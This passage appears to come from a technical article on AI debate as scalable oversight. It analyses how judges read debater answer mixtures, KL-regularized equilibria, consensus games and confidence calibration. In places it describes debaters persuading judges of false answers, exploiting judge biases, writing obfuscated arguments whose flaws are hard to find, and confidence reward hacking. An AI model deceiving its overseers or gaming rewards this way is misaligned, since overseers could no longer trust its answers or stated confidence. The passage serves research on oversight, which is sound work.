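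The judges in the experiment could not easily have made this calculation. In consultancy, they learned from the instructions only that the consultant was arguing for the correct or incorrect answer. In debates, they were not told which debater had the model's preferred answer. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions on which the model chose wrongly were harder than average. They suggest this explains why judges did worse against wrong consultants in the open version than in the assigned version, where wrong answers came up equally often on easy and hard questions.

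Deferring to the model would also defeat the purpose of training. If the judge upheld every answer, true and false answers would get the same reward, so nothing in the reward would keep the model right 84% of the time. A developer who wants the best guess about one question should use the information in the model's choice, but rewarding true answers requires a judge that can reject false ones, even if this sometimes makes its verdicts less accurate.

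What a judge can infer from one sampled answer depends partly on how well the judge reasons. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, all from the version in which debaters are assigned their answers. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw, so a better judge could have learned more from the same arguments.

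### Choices after training

All of these measurements come from models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also point out that their models had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for false answers. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger asked whether arguing for the answer it believes is still an AI's best strategy once it has been trained to be as convincing as possible. If it isn't, the 84% could fall with training, and a judge who still relied on that figure would be overconfident.

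The experiment by Khan and colleagues gives some reason to expect a difference between debate and consultancy. They made models more persuasive without retraining them, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from arguing for the correct answer. Among consultants, the selection helped those arguing for the wrong answer more, and the judge's accuracy fell. As the pressure to persuade grows, a consultant might therefore have less reason to choose the correct answer, while a debater might have more. But selecting among arguments is only a rough substitute for training, and neither the consultants nor the debaters could choose their answers.

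Later work did train the models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate after models were trained to debate copies of themselves. In Google DeepMind's 2026 mathematics experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver chose its own answers, which is closer to Roger's question. Adding a critic helped in that experiment, which supports using open debate rather than open consultancy as a source of reward, at least where a critic can point to a specific mistake in a solution.

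In both open formats, only one model's choice counts. Kenton and colleagues suggest another version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer, as they can in the original debate game. The judge would then also have to decide what their agreement meant, and two copies of one model might agree only because they had made the same mistake.

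## How does KL regularization change what the mixture means?

The equilibria described so far assume that debaters are rewarded only for winning. With a KL penalty for diverging from the reference policy, an optimal debater mixes even where it would otherwise always give the same answer. Its mixture depends on both which answers win and how likely the reference policy is to give each one.

### The regularized mixture

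As before, u(a) is the expected margin of answer a against the opponent's mixture, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1. If the penalty applies only to the choice of answer, the debater maximizes

Σ π(a) u(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

At the best mixture, the debater can't gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another. An extra bit of probability must therefore be worth the same on every answer. Its worth is the derivative of the objective, u(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

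π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(u(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. No other mixture does as well. According to an identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), any other mixture falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from this one.

Comparing two answers removes Z:

ln(π(a)/π(b)) = ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (u(a) − u(b))/β.

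The first term on the right measures how strongly the reference policy favors a over b. The second measures how much better a does than b with the judge, divided by the regularization strength. Neither term is a credence, although the debater's credences can influence both.

In a debate, u(a) depends on the opponent, which trains under the same penalty, so both mixtures have to satisfy the formula at once. The mixture also depends on the scale of the reward. If a loss counted as 0 instead of −1, all differences in reward would halve, and β would have to halve to produce the same mixture.

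### Why false answers stay in the mixture

The exponential is never zero, so a debater gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a corollary for a generator with the same kind of penalty. When the reference policy is a language model, that usually means every answer, because the model gives some probability to every possible next token, though some sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones.

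A false answer in the mixture therefore does not show doubt or intent. A debater may be certain that the answer is false, and lose whenever it gives it, yet still give it occasionally because reducing its small remaining probability to zero would increase the KL penalty more than the reward.

An answer becomes more common than it was in the reference policy only if its expected margin is above β ln Z, a threshold that is the same for all answers. So if a false answer has become more common, the reward favors it, and if it has become rarer, its remaining probability is left over from the reference policy. Under the functional definition of lying, a false answer is a lie if training preserved it because it misleads. Only false answers that have become more common would meet that definition.

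### The same credences under different penalties

In the earlier game with three answers, both debaters have credences of 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C, and the expected margin between two answers is 0.8 times the difference in credence. Without a penalty, both always answer A. With one, the opponent's mixture shifts all three expected margins by the same amount, which cancels, so

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(0.8 c(a)/β),

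where c(a) is the credence in a. For a uniform reference policy and β = 0.4, the three exponentials are 3.32, 1.82 and 1.22. Dividing each by their sum gives the first row of this illustrative table.

| Reference policy | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Equal to the credences | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The debater's credences are the same in every row. Someone who read the mixtures as credences would conclude from the first row that the debater is less sure of A than it is, and from the second that it is far more sure.

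The third row is the least intuitive. The debater gives A 75% of the time, although A is true only 60% of the time and the KL penalty pulls the debater toward a calibrated reference policy. The evidence for A counts twice. It makes the reference policy favor A over B by 2 to 1, and it also makes A more likely to win, which multiplies those odds by 1.8. The mixture returns to the credences only as β becomes very large, when the reward has little effect.

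### Different beliefs, same mixture

Suppose one debater is certain that A is true and trains with β = 0.4. Another has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in each of B and C, and trains with β = 0.16. Both start from a uniform reference policy. A's advantage over either alternative is 0.8 × 1 / 0.4 = 2 for the certain debater and 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.16 = 2 for the unsure one. Both answer A, B and C with probabilities 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so we couldn't distinguish them by their answers, however many runs we sampled.

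A judge who knew β, the reference policy and how the margins depend on credence could work backwards from the mixture:

c(a) − c(b) = (β/0.8) × [ln(π(a)/π(b)) − ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))].

For the mixture in the first row of the table, this gives a difference of 0.3 between A and B and 0.2 between B and C. Since the credences sum to 1, the credence in A must be (1 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.6. If the judge mistakenly used β = 0.2, it would get credences of about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. If it used β = 0.8, it would get −0.13 for C, which would at least reveal the mistake, since a credence can't be negative.

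The mixture depends on the 0.8 as much as on β. The 0.8 reflects how reliable the judge is, and a more reliable judge has the same effect on the mixture as a weaker penalty. The method also fails when the margins don't depend on what the debaters believe. In the game where both debaters know that the proof is sound, working backwards would reveal the judge's biases but nothing about what the debaters believe.

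β may not even be constant. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that the first work to train language models on human feedback chose a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β. If the model moved too far from the reference policy, β grew, and if it stayed too close, β shrank.

Such a controller could produce exactly the confusion described above. The certain debater and the unsure one both have a divergence of 0.43 from the uniform policy. If a controller aimed for 0.43 on this question, it would settle at β = 0.4 for the first and β = 0.16 for the second, and so remove the difference between their mixtures. (A real controller averages over many questions, so some differences between questions would survive.)

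### Does the debate still filter the answers?

Without a KL penalty, the debate added nothing to a pure hedge, because every answer given positive probability did equally well. A KL penalty changes this by keeping some probability on losing answers.

The certain debater gives the true answer 79% of the time. Against a copy of itself, that answer has an expected margin of 0.8 × 0.21, or about 0.17. The true answer therefore wins 0.79 × 1.17, or about 92%, of debates, by the formula for upheld answers, π(a)(1 + u(a)). A user who saw only a sampled answer would not get this improvement.

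The unsure debater has the same mixture but gives the true answer only 51% of the time. With a debate, the answer the judge upholds is true 63% of the time. That is slightly better than the 60% from always answering A, since the judge has nothing to choose between when both debaters give the same answer. This supports some regularization in debate, provided the judge usually recognizes the truth.

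The result can be the opposite when the judge has a bias that debaters can exploit. In the game with the sound proof, the false answer F2 beats the true answer T. Suppose the reference policy is fairly honest and says T 90% of the time, F1 5% and F2 5%. Solving the formula for both debaters at once gives these illustrative figures:

| β | Sampled answer is true | Upheld answer is true |
|---|---|---|
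| Very large | 90% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 27% |
| Close to zero | 14% | 14% |

With β at 0.4 or 0.1, a user would do better to take a sampled answer and skip the debate. F2 wins more often than it loses, and the penalty keeps the debaters from using it often enough to erase its advantage. An honest reference policy makes the sampled answers more honest, but at β = 0.1 the reward has already undone most of that effect.

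### Is the mixture a Bayesian posterior?

The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with π_ref(a) as the prior and exp(u(a)/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is the best way to understand the penalty. With the penalty, training updates the original model on evidence from the reward instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring outputs. The paper also notes that a full distribution over answers can be a useful measure of the model's uncertainty.

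If this is right, a regularized debater's mixture is a posterior, but it need not represent the debater's updated credences, because the reward determines what the posterior is about. In one of the paper's examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the trained model then samples from the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

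The equivalent reward in a debate would be the logarithm of an answer's probability of winning against the reference policy. With β = 1, training would produce the reference policy's distribution over answers, conditioned on winning. Winning answers are distributed the same way when both debaters sample from the reference policy. This distribution is a posterior over which answers win, and it is only as good a guide to the truth as the judge is.

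The debater's mixture is a posterior about the question itself only if the reference policy matches the debater's prior credences and the reward is the log-likelihood of its evidence. Suppose 90% of proofs are sound and the reference policy answers "sound" 90% of the time. A check flags 80% of flawed proofs and 20% of sound ones, and it has flagged this proof. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the proof is flawed is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. If the reward is ln 0.8 for answering "flawed" and ln 0.2 for answering "sound", a debater with β = 1 answers "flawed" 31% of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 64% of the time, as if two independent checks had flagged the proof. With β = 2, it does so 18% of the time, as if the check's evidence had half its weight.

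The reward for winning a debate is not on this scale. In the game with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, β must be about 0.35 to give the right ratio of A to B but about 0.15 to give the right ratio of B to C, so no single β reproduces all three credences.

A developer could design a reward that makes the trained mixture match the debater's credences. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives an example in which the reward is positive for outputs that the reference policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often, so that training produces exactly the desired distribution. For a uniform reference policy and β = 0.4, the rewards for A, B and C would be about 0.24, −0.04 and −0.48. But the developer would already have to know the debater's credences to set these rewards.

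Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and admit that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to read the mixture as a belief, because β determines how many times the evidence counts. They also distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach it, and a real debater's mixture can be wrong for both reasons.

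### How much of the mixture survives in practice?

In the examples above, β was large enough to keep several answers in regular use. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that with the settings developers commonly use, even a perfectly trained model usually concentrates on very few outputs.

One cause is a weak penalty. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the better answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. The other answer keeps a nonzero probability, as the corollary about false answers requires, but in practice it would never be sampled.

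This makes some mixtures easier to interpret. If a fully trained debater splits 70/30 between two answers with β = 0.001 and a uniform reference policy, the answers' expected margins differ by only 0.001 × ln(0.7/0.3), or less than 0.001. A penalty this small can't sustain the split unless the two answers do almost equally well, either because the opponent's mixture has made them equal, as in a hedge, or because the judge doesn't distinguish between them. In practice, a debater may also show such a split because training stopped early.

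The penalty also preserves the relative probabilities of answers that earn the same reward. Their ratio in the optimal mixture is the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. A debater could therefore favor one of two equally successful answers simply because an earlier model did.

If the rewards differ, β determines which answer is more common. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer earned 1.0 and another earned 0.75 but was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy. The formula predicts that they become equally common at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the higher-reward answer became the more common one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

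Popular misconceptions could put a debater in a similar position. Suppose a reference policy gives a common false answer 80% of the time and the true one 20%, and the true answer has a margin of 0.8 over the false one. The debater gives the true answer more often than the false one only if β is below about 0.58. At β = 0.4, a debater that is certain of the truth still repeats the misconception on 35% of runs.

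GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across many settings of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already produced more often. The formula explains why 1 remained more likely than 2, but not why 2 disappeared, unless the original model almost never produced it. It also doesn't explain why any run would end up producing only 2.

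The path that training takes probably matters here. In the equation from Sinha and colleagues, training makes the more common of two equally good answers relatively more likely, and they describe the KL penalty as merely opposing this pressure. With their correction for answer frequency, the penalty simply sets a compromise between the reference policy and probabilities proportional to the rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the conference version of the work by GX-Chen and colleagues, attributes mode collapse to the objective, whatever algorithm optimizes it.

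GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different correction. They take the answers above a reward threshold, find the one most likely under the reference policy, and raise the rewards of the others just enough to cancel its advantage. All the answers above the threshold are then equally likely at the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs learned to produce the two numbers about equally often. In a drug design task, the method also raised the average number of distinct high-reward molecules from 1,614 to 1,796 at the stricter of two thresholds, although the results varied considerably between runs. This method would train a debater to give every answer above the reward threshold equally often, so its mixture would carry even less information about its credences.

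The formula also depends on the direction of the divergence. If developers penalize KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref), GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes

π(a) = β π_ref(a) / (Λ − u(a)),

where Λ is a number larger than every reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the game with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1 then give about 0.81, 0.12 and 0.08. The answer C is more than four times as common as under the usual penalty. Someone trying to recover the credences would need to know which penalty the developers used, and the developers themselves might be mistaken. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that implementations of GRPO may have estimated the second kind of penalty while intending the first.

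Researchers disagree about how much this choice matters. GX-Chen and colleagues think the variety of answers depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the field has neglected alternatives to the usual penalty and that a better divergence can make reasoning models more diverse. The two positions are compatible if a different divergence helps in practice but doesn't guarantee variety.

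### The Consensus Game

A KL penalty can also help players choose between equilibria. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) used it this way in *The Consensus Game* to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. Their starting point was that a model may give an answer when asked a question directly and reject it when asked whether it is correct.

Their game has two players, a generator and a discriminator, both based on the same model:

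1. A coin flip determines whether the generator should answer correctly or incorrectly. Only the generator sees the result.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list of candidates.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received.
4. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

Unlike debaters, these players want the same outcome, and their reward doesn't depend on the truth. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. The generator could answer "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect. If the discriminator labels "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect, both players win every time, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

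To steer the players away from such equilibria, Jacob and colleagues penalize each one for departing from its initial policy, which comes from the model's own probabilities. At an equilibrium with this penalty, the generator's mixture when told to be correct is

π(a) ∝ π_initial(a) exp(P("correct" | a) / 2λ),

where P("correct" | a) is the discriminator's probability that a is a correct answer and λ plays the role of β. This is the same formula as for debaters, with the discriminator's approval in place of the margin. In all the main experiments λ was 0.1, so the discriminator could multiply the odds between two answers by at most e⁵, or about 148.

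The players approach an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting their policies to each other's average past behavior for 5,000 rounds, while the model's weights stay fixed. Jacob and colleagues then select the candidate with the highest final probability. The following table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaMA-13B, a small model by current standards. The tests cover many academic subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC), reading comprehension (RACE), and helpful, honest and harmless behavior (HHH).

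| Test | Model's ordinary ranking | Initial generator | Initial discriminator | Discriminator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-Middle | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE-High | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The much larger PaLM-540B scored 53.0% on ARC-Challenge. But on that test and on RACE-High, about three quarters of the improvement over the ordinary ranking came from the initial generator, which compares how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a correct one and when asked for an incorrect one. On MMLU, all of the improvement came from the game.

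On HHH, the game scored lower than the initial discriminator. Jacob and colleagues raised the score to 70.6% by weakening the generator's penalty to 0.01 and strengthening the discriminator's to 1.0, which kept the discriminator, the better player, close to where it started. On grade-school mathematics, the game scored 23.0%, compared with 22.5% for a majority vote over the same 20 attempts.

These results don't show that the mixtures are calibrated. Jacob and colleagues say that their adjustment yields a well-calibrated generator and discriminator, but they report only accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ranked first, so it would be the same whether the top answer had a probability of 51% or 99%.

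The game can turn calibrated probabilities into overconfident ones. Suppose there are two candidate answers, and both players initially give A a 60% probability of being correct. With λ = 0.1, each player's slight preference for A strengthens the other's until both give A a probability of about 99.5%. Neither player gains any information about the question, since both estimates come from the same model.

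In this example, the penalty doesn't eliminate the perverse equilibrium either. In that equilibrium, both players treat A as the correct answer only about 1% of the time. The players don't reach it because they start from their initial policies, which favor the correct answer. If those policies favored a false answer, the same process would make the players almost certain of it.

### The Bayesian Decoding Game

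Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, build on this method with their Bayesian Decoding Game. A generator and a verifier earn a reward for ranking the candidates in the same order, minus a penalty for the largest gap between their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the game has n! equilibria for n candidates, one for every possible ranking. So the connection to the truth again has to come from the initial policies.

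Each player responds to the other's most recent policy, whereas the Consensus Game uses an average over all earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues report that players reach agreement about 30 times faster this way. The update also measures each change from the player's previous policy, not from its initial one. Because this reference policy changes during the game, the formula for a fixed reference policy doesn't describe the players' final policies.

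With LLaMA-13B, the new game was more accurate than the Consensus Game on MMLU (46.9% against 45.1%), ARC-Easy (78.1% against 76.4%) and ARC-Challenge (62.2% against 61.4%). It did worse on RACE-High (60.3% against 62.8%) and slightly worse on grade-school mathematics.

After the players agree, Zhang and colleagues label the top half of the candidates correct and the bottom half incorrect. On a question with four options and one right answer, at least one label must be wrong. They then combine each candidate's score with a separate measure of how clearly it relates to the question, to find "specious" candidates that sound plausible but may mislead people. They call this step "ambiguity calibration", but it identifies candidates whose ranking is unstable and doesn't test whether the probabilities are calibrated.

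They also asked experts and non-experts to assess 200 samples under time pressure, and report that both groups were faster and more accurate with the game's help. This test is closer to the purpose of debate because it measures whether people reach better verdicts. But people could benefit from a better ranking even if the probabilities behind it were badly overconfident.

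## Can a debater state its uncertainty instead of sampling from it?

A debater with credences of 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C could state them. The judge would not need repeated samples, and the debater would never have to assert B. But a debater trained to win will state its real credences only if it could not win more often by saying something else.

### Admitting ignorance

The simplest way to state uncertainty is to say "I don't know". Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that she can't counter with an incomparable advantage of Alaska.

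Debaters can also test a claim that a question would take too long to settle. Suppose Alice says that 100 moves are too few to show who wins a certain board game. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves, and otherwise her ignorance was justified.

If debaters didn't have to justify saying "I don't know", it could become the winning answer to every question, which would make debate useless. Even a small bias in the judge could cause this. If "nobody can know" won 51% of debates against every definite answer, optimal debaters would always give it, even when they knew the truth. Developers would notice such an extreme result. Irving and colleagues note that the opposite failure is harder to detect. In that case, Alice gives a definite answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob can't win by pointing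 this out.

With known questions, developers can directly set the penalty for a wrong answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz devised by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A debater that is 60% sure of A expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it abstains. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, so the debater answers. Its choice shows only whether its credence is above or below the threshold.

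Irving and colleagues also suggest that debaters state a confidence for each point they make. Normally, a debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. That rule is unfair to an argument built from many pieces of weak evidence, because some of them will probably be wrong. If Alice says a point is only 60% likely, Bob must show that 60% is too high. Irving and colleagues caution that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge, so the idea would need testing.

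### A debate with a probability as its only equilibrium answer

Kovařík and Carey analyze a version of feature debate in which the question is how likely something is and every argument is an independent piece of evidence. The judge starts with prior odds, and each argument multiplies them by a fixed factor. One debater presents the strongest evidence for "yes" and the other the strongest evidence for "no". The order of the arguments doesn't affect the product, so both debaters can calculate the judge's final belief in advance. A debater scores higher the closer its answer is to that belief, so the only equilibrium is for both to answer with that probability.

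The answer can be badly wrong if the debate is too short. Suppose the prior odds are even, two arguments for "yes" each multiply the odds by 4, and ten arguments for "no" each halve them. If each debater can make only two arguments, the final odds are (4 × 4)/(2 × 2), or 4 to 1, so both debaters answer 80%. With all twelve arguments, the odds would be 16 to 1,024, and the right answer would be about 1.5%. In general, the error in the log odds is the difference between the evidence each side had no room to present.

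The debaters in this model can see all the evidence, so their own credence is 1.5%. They say 80% because that is what the judge will believe.

A careful judge could at least tell that the 80% is provisional. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, each unseen argument for "no" can at most halve the odds. If the judge also knows that there are twelve arguments in total, the eight unseen ones could lower the odds from 4 to 1 to 4/2⁸, or 1 to 64, as they would in this example.

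An answer of 50% can mislead in the same way. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features are present, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The judge stays at 50% until the last feature is revealed. Kovařík and Carey show that if neither debater has enough turns to reveal every feature on their own, both answer 50% even though they know the truth. Their answer correctly describes what the debate can establish but misstates what they believe.

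### When the right answer is itself random

For some questions, the right answer is a probability even if the debater knows everything relevant. If 70% of reviewers would accept a proof, the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer accepts it is 70%. A debater that has to imitate a random reviewer should therefore say "accept" on 70% of runs. This 70/30 mixture would be accurate without reflecting any uncertainty the debater has about the proof.

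Long random processes are harder to debate than deterministic ones. If a simulation is deterministic, the debaters can find a mistake by repeated halving. Alice gives the state at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half is wrong, and they continue with that half until they disagree about a single step. A million steps take about 20 rounds. But if the steps are random, Alice can choose their outcomes to suit her answer.

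Suppose she has to simulate 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads. Bob can't point to a wrong step, since heads was a plausible result of each toss. Yet an honest simulation would produce between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time.

Bob can expose this particular trick by counting the heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a revealing statistic always exists. They consider two other remedies:

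- The question could fix the random numbers in advance, which would make the simulation deterministic. But if the process is chaotic, debaters probably couldn't learn to predict its exact result.
- Bob could present a second plausible simulation that leads to a different conclusion. But he could also use this method to discredit a simulation that was perfectly typical.

### Stating the odds and drawing together

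Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, stop Alice from choosing the random outcomes. In their protocol, she carries out a long computation in which some steps depend on human judgment, and people may disagree about those steps. Each step works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the result is "yes".
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's number. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum.
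3. If what remains is no greater than Alice's probability, the result is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then collects many human judgments on that step and checks whether she was close enough.

If Alice gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 and the debaters pick the numbers 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the result is "yes". The draw is fair as long as one of the debaters picks its number at random. Alice can't arrange 100 heads in a row, and if she misstates the odds, Bob can have them checked.

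Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%. She is forecasting what people would say, so she could be certain the study was sound and still be right to say 75%.

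The check may miss small errors in the odds, which can add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition: if no single judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K* times δ, for some constant *K*. Suppose 1,000 people would all answer "no" to a question. If each had a 0.1% chance of answering "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of an odd number of "yes" answers would jump from zero to 43%. Debaters can therefore use slightly inaccurate odds to settle a question about the average, but not one about whether the count is odd.

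Under this condition, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whatever its opponent does. Taking the majority of 101 debates would raise this to about 98%. The number of human judgments grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. With the constants in the published protocol, however, a disputed step requires about 20 million judgments even if *K* is 1, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing how that number grows. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately.

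### Estimating probabilities when nobody can find the flaw

Bob can dispute a wrong step only if he can find it. In some forms of debate, a dishonest debater can quickly write an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent exponentially long to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, addresses this problem by having one player assign probabilities. The prover breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover can then argue that an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the sub-claims. If an argument has a flaw, the estimator can lower its estimates across the whole argument without locating it. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't show which estimate is wrong.

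Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. An estimate of 99% for each step is then calibrated. If the conclusion needs every step and we treat the steps as independent, its probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With estimates of 99.9%, it would be about 90%. Whether the conclusion looks probable therefore depends on a difference of less than one percentage point per step, which would be very hard to argue about.

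The protocol's stability condition excludes arguments like this one. It requires that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims not change the conclusion much. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument for its claim, and it may be unable to find one for some true claims.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Outside debate, several groups have trained language models to state probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduce a method called RLCR, in which a model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

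correctness − (*q* − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true credence, which makes this a proper scoring rule. The *p*² term also gives the model a reason to choose the most likely answer. The debater with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would answer A on every run, say that it was 60% sure, and expect a reward of 0.36. If it claimed to be 90% sure of A, it would expect 0.27. If it answered B and honestly stated 30% confidence, it would expect 0.09. The debater can therefore report its doubt without the loss of accuracy that comes from sampling its answers.

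The penalty has to square the difference. If it were the absolute difference between *q* and correctness, the same debater would do best by claiming to be 100% sure of A.

The reward for correctness is also needed. With the Brier score alone, an honest answer of A would earn −0.24 on average, but the debater could earn zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and report that it can arise on practical datasets. One of their theorems shows that the RLCR reward equals what a model would earn by taking the abstention quiz at every threshold *t* at once, with weight 2(1 − *t*). Stating 60% is equivalent to answering at every threshold below 60% and abstaining at every threshold above.

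Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions that required combining information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the text didn't always contain the answer. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

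| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks, training roughly halved the error, but it was still substantial. The training used no KL penalty, so no reference policy pulled the stated confidences away from the values that maximized the reward.

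Damani and colleagues also measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the words of its final answer. For the model trained only on correctness, this gave a calibration error of 0.36. The model usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then assigned its words a probability close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning had been.

### Stating several answers at once

A debater could also list its candidate answers with a probability for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this with three answers per response. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. In one example, the model gave 40% to tuberculosis and 30% each to pneumonia and bronchitis.

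On medical diagnosis, the lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. The lists also used fewer tokens, 510 compared with 1,378. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Training a debater to describe its alternatives could therefore make its best answer worse.

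The stated confidences also tended to add up to 100%, even when all three answers were probably wrong. On factual questions with missing paragraphs, the lists contained the right answer less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been well below 100%. The calibration error for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. A judge who believed such a list would give no probability to an answer the debater hadn't considered.

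### Reading the confidence without sampling it

When a model states its confidence in text, that number is itself a random draw. If the model should say 60% but says 50% on half of its runs and 70% on the other half, its average is right, but its expected Brier score is worse by 0.01. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that models use only a handful of different numbers, so right and wrong answers often get the same confidence.

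The CREDO method reserves two tokens for expressing high and low confidence. After the model answers, its confidence is the probability of the high-confidence token divided by the combined probability of the two. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the confidence is 75%. Next-token probabilities normally don't reveal a credence, but CREDO's training directly adjusts this ratio to match whether the answers are right.

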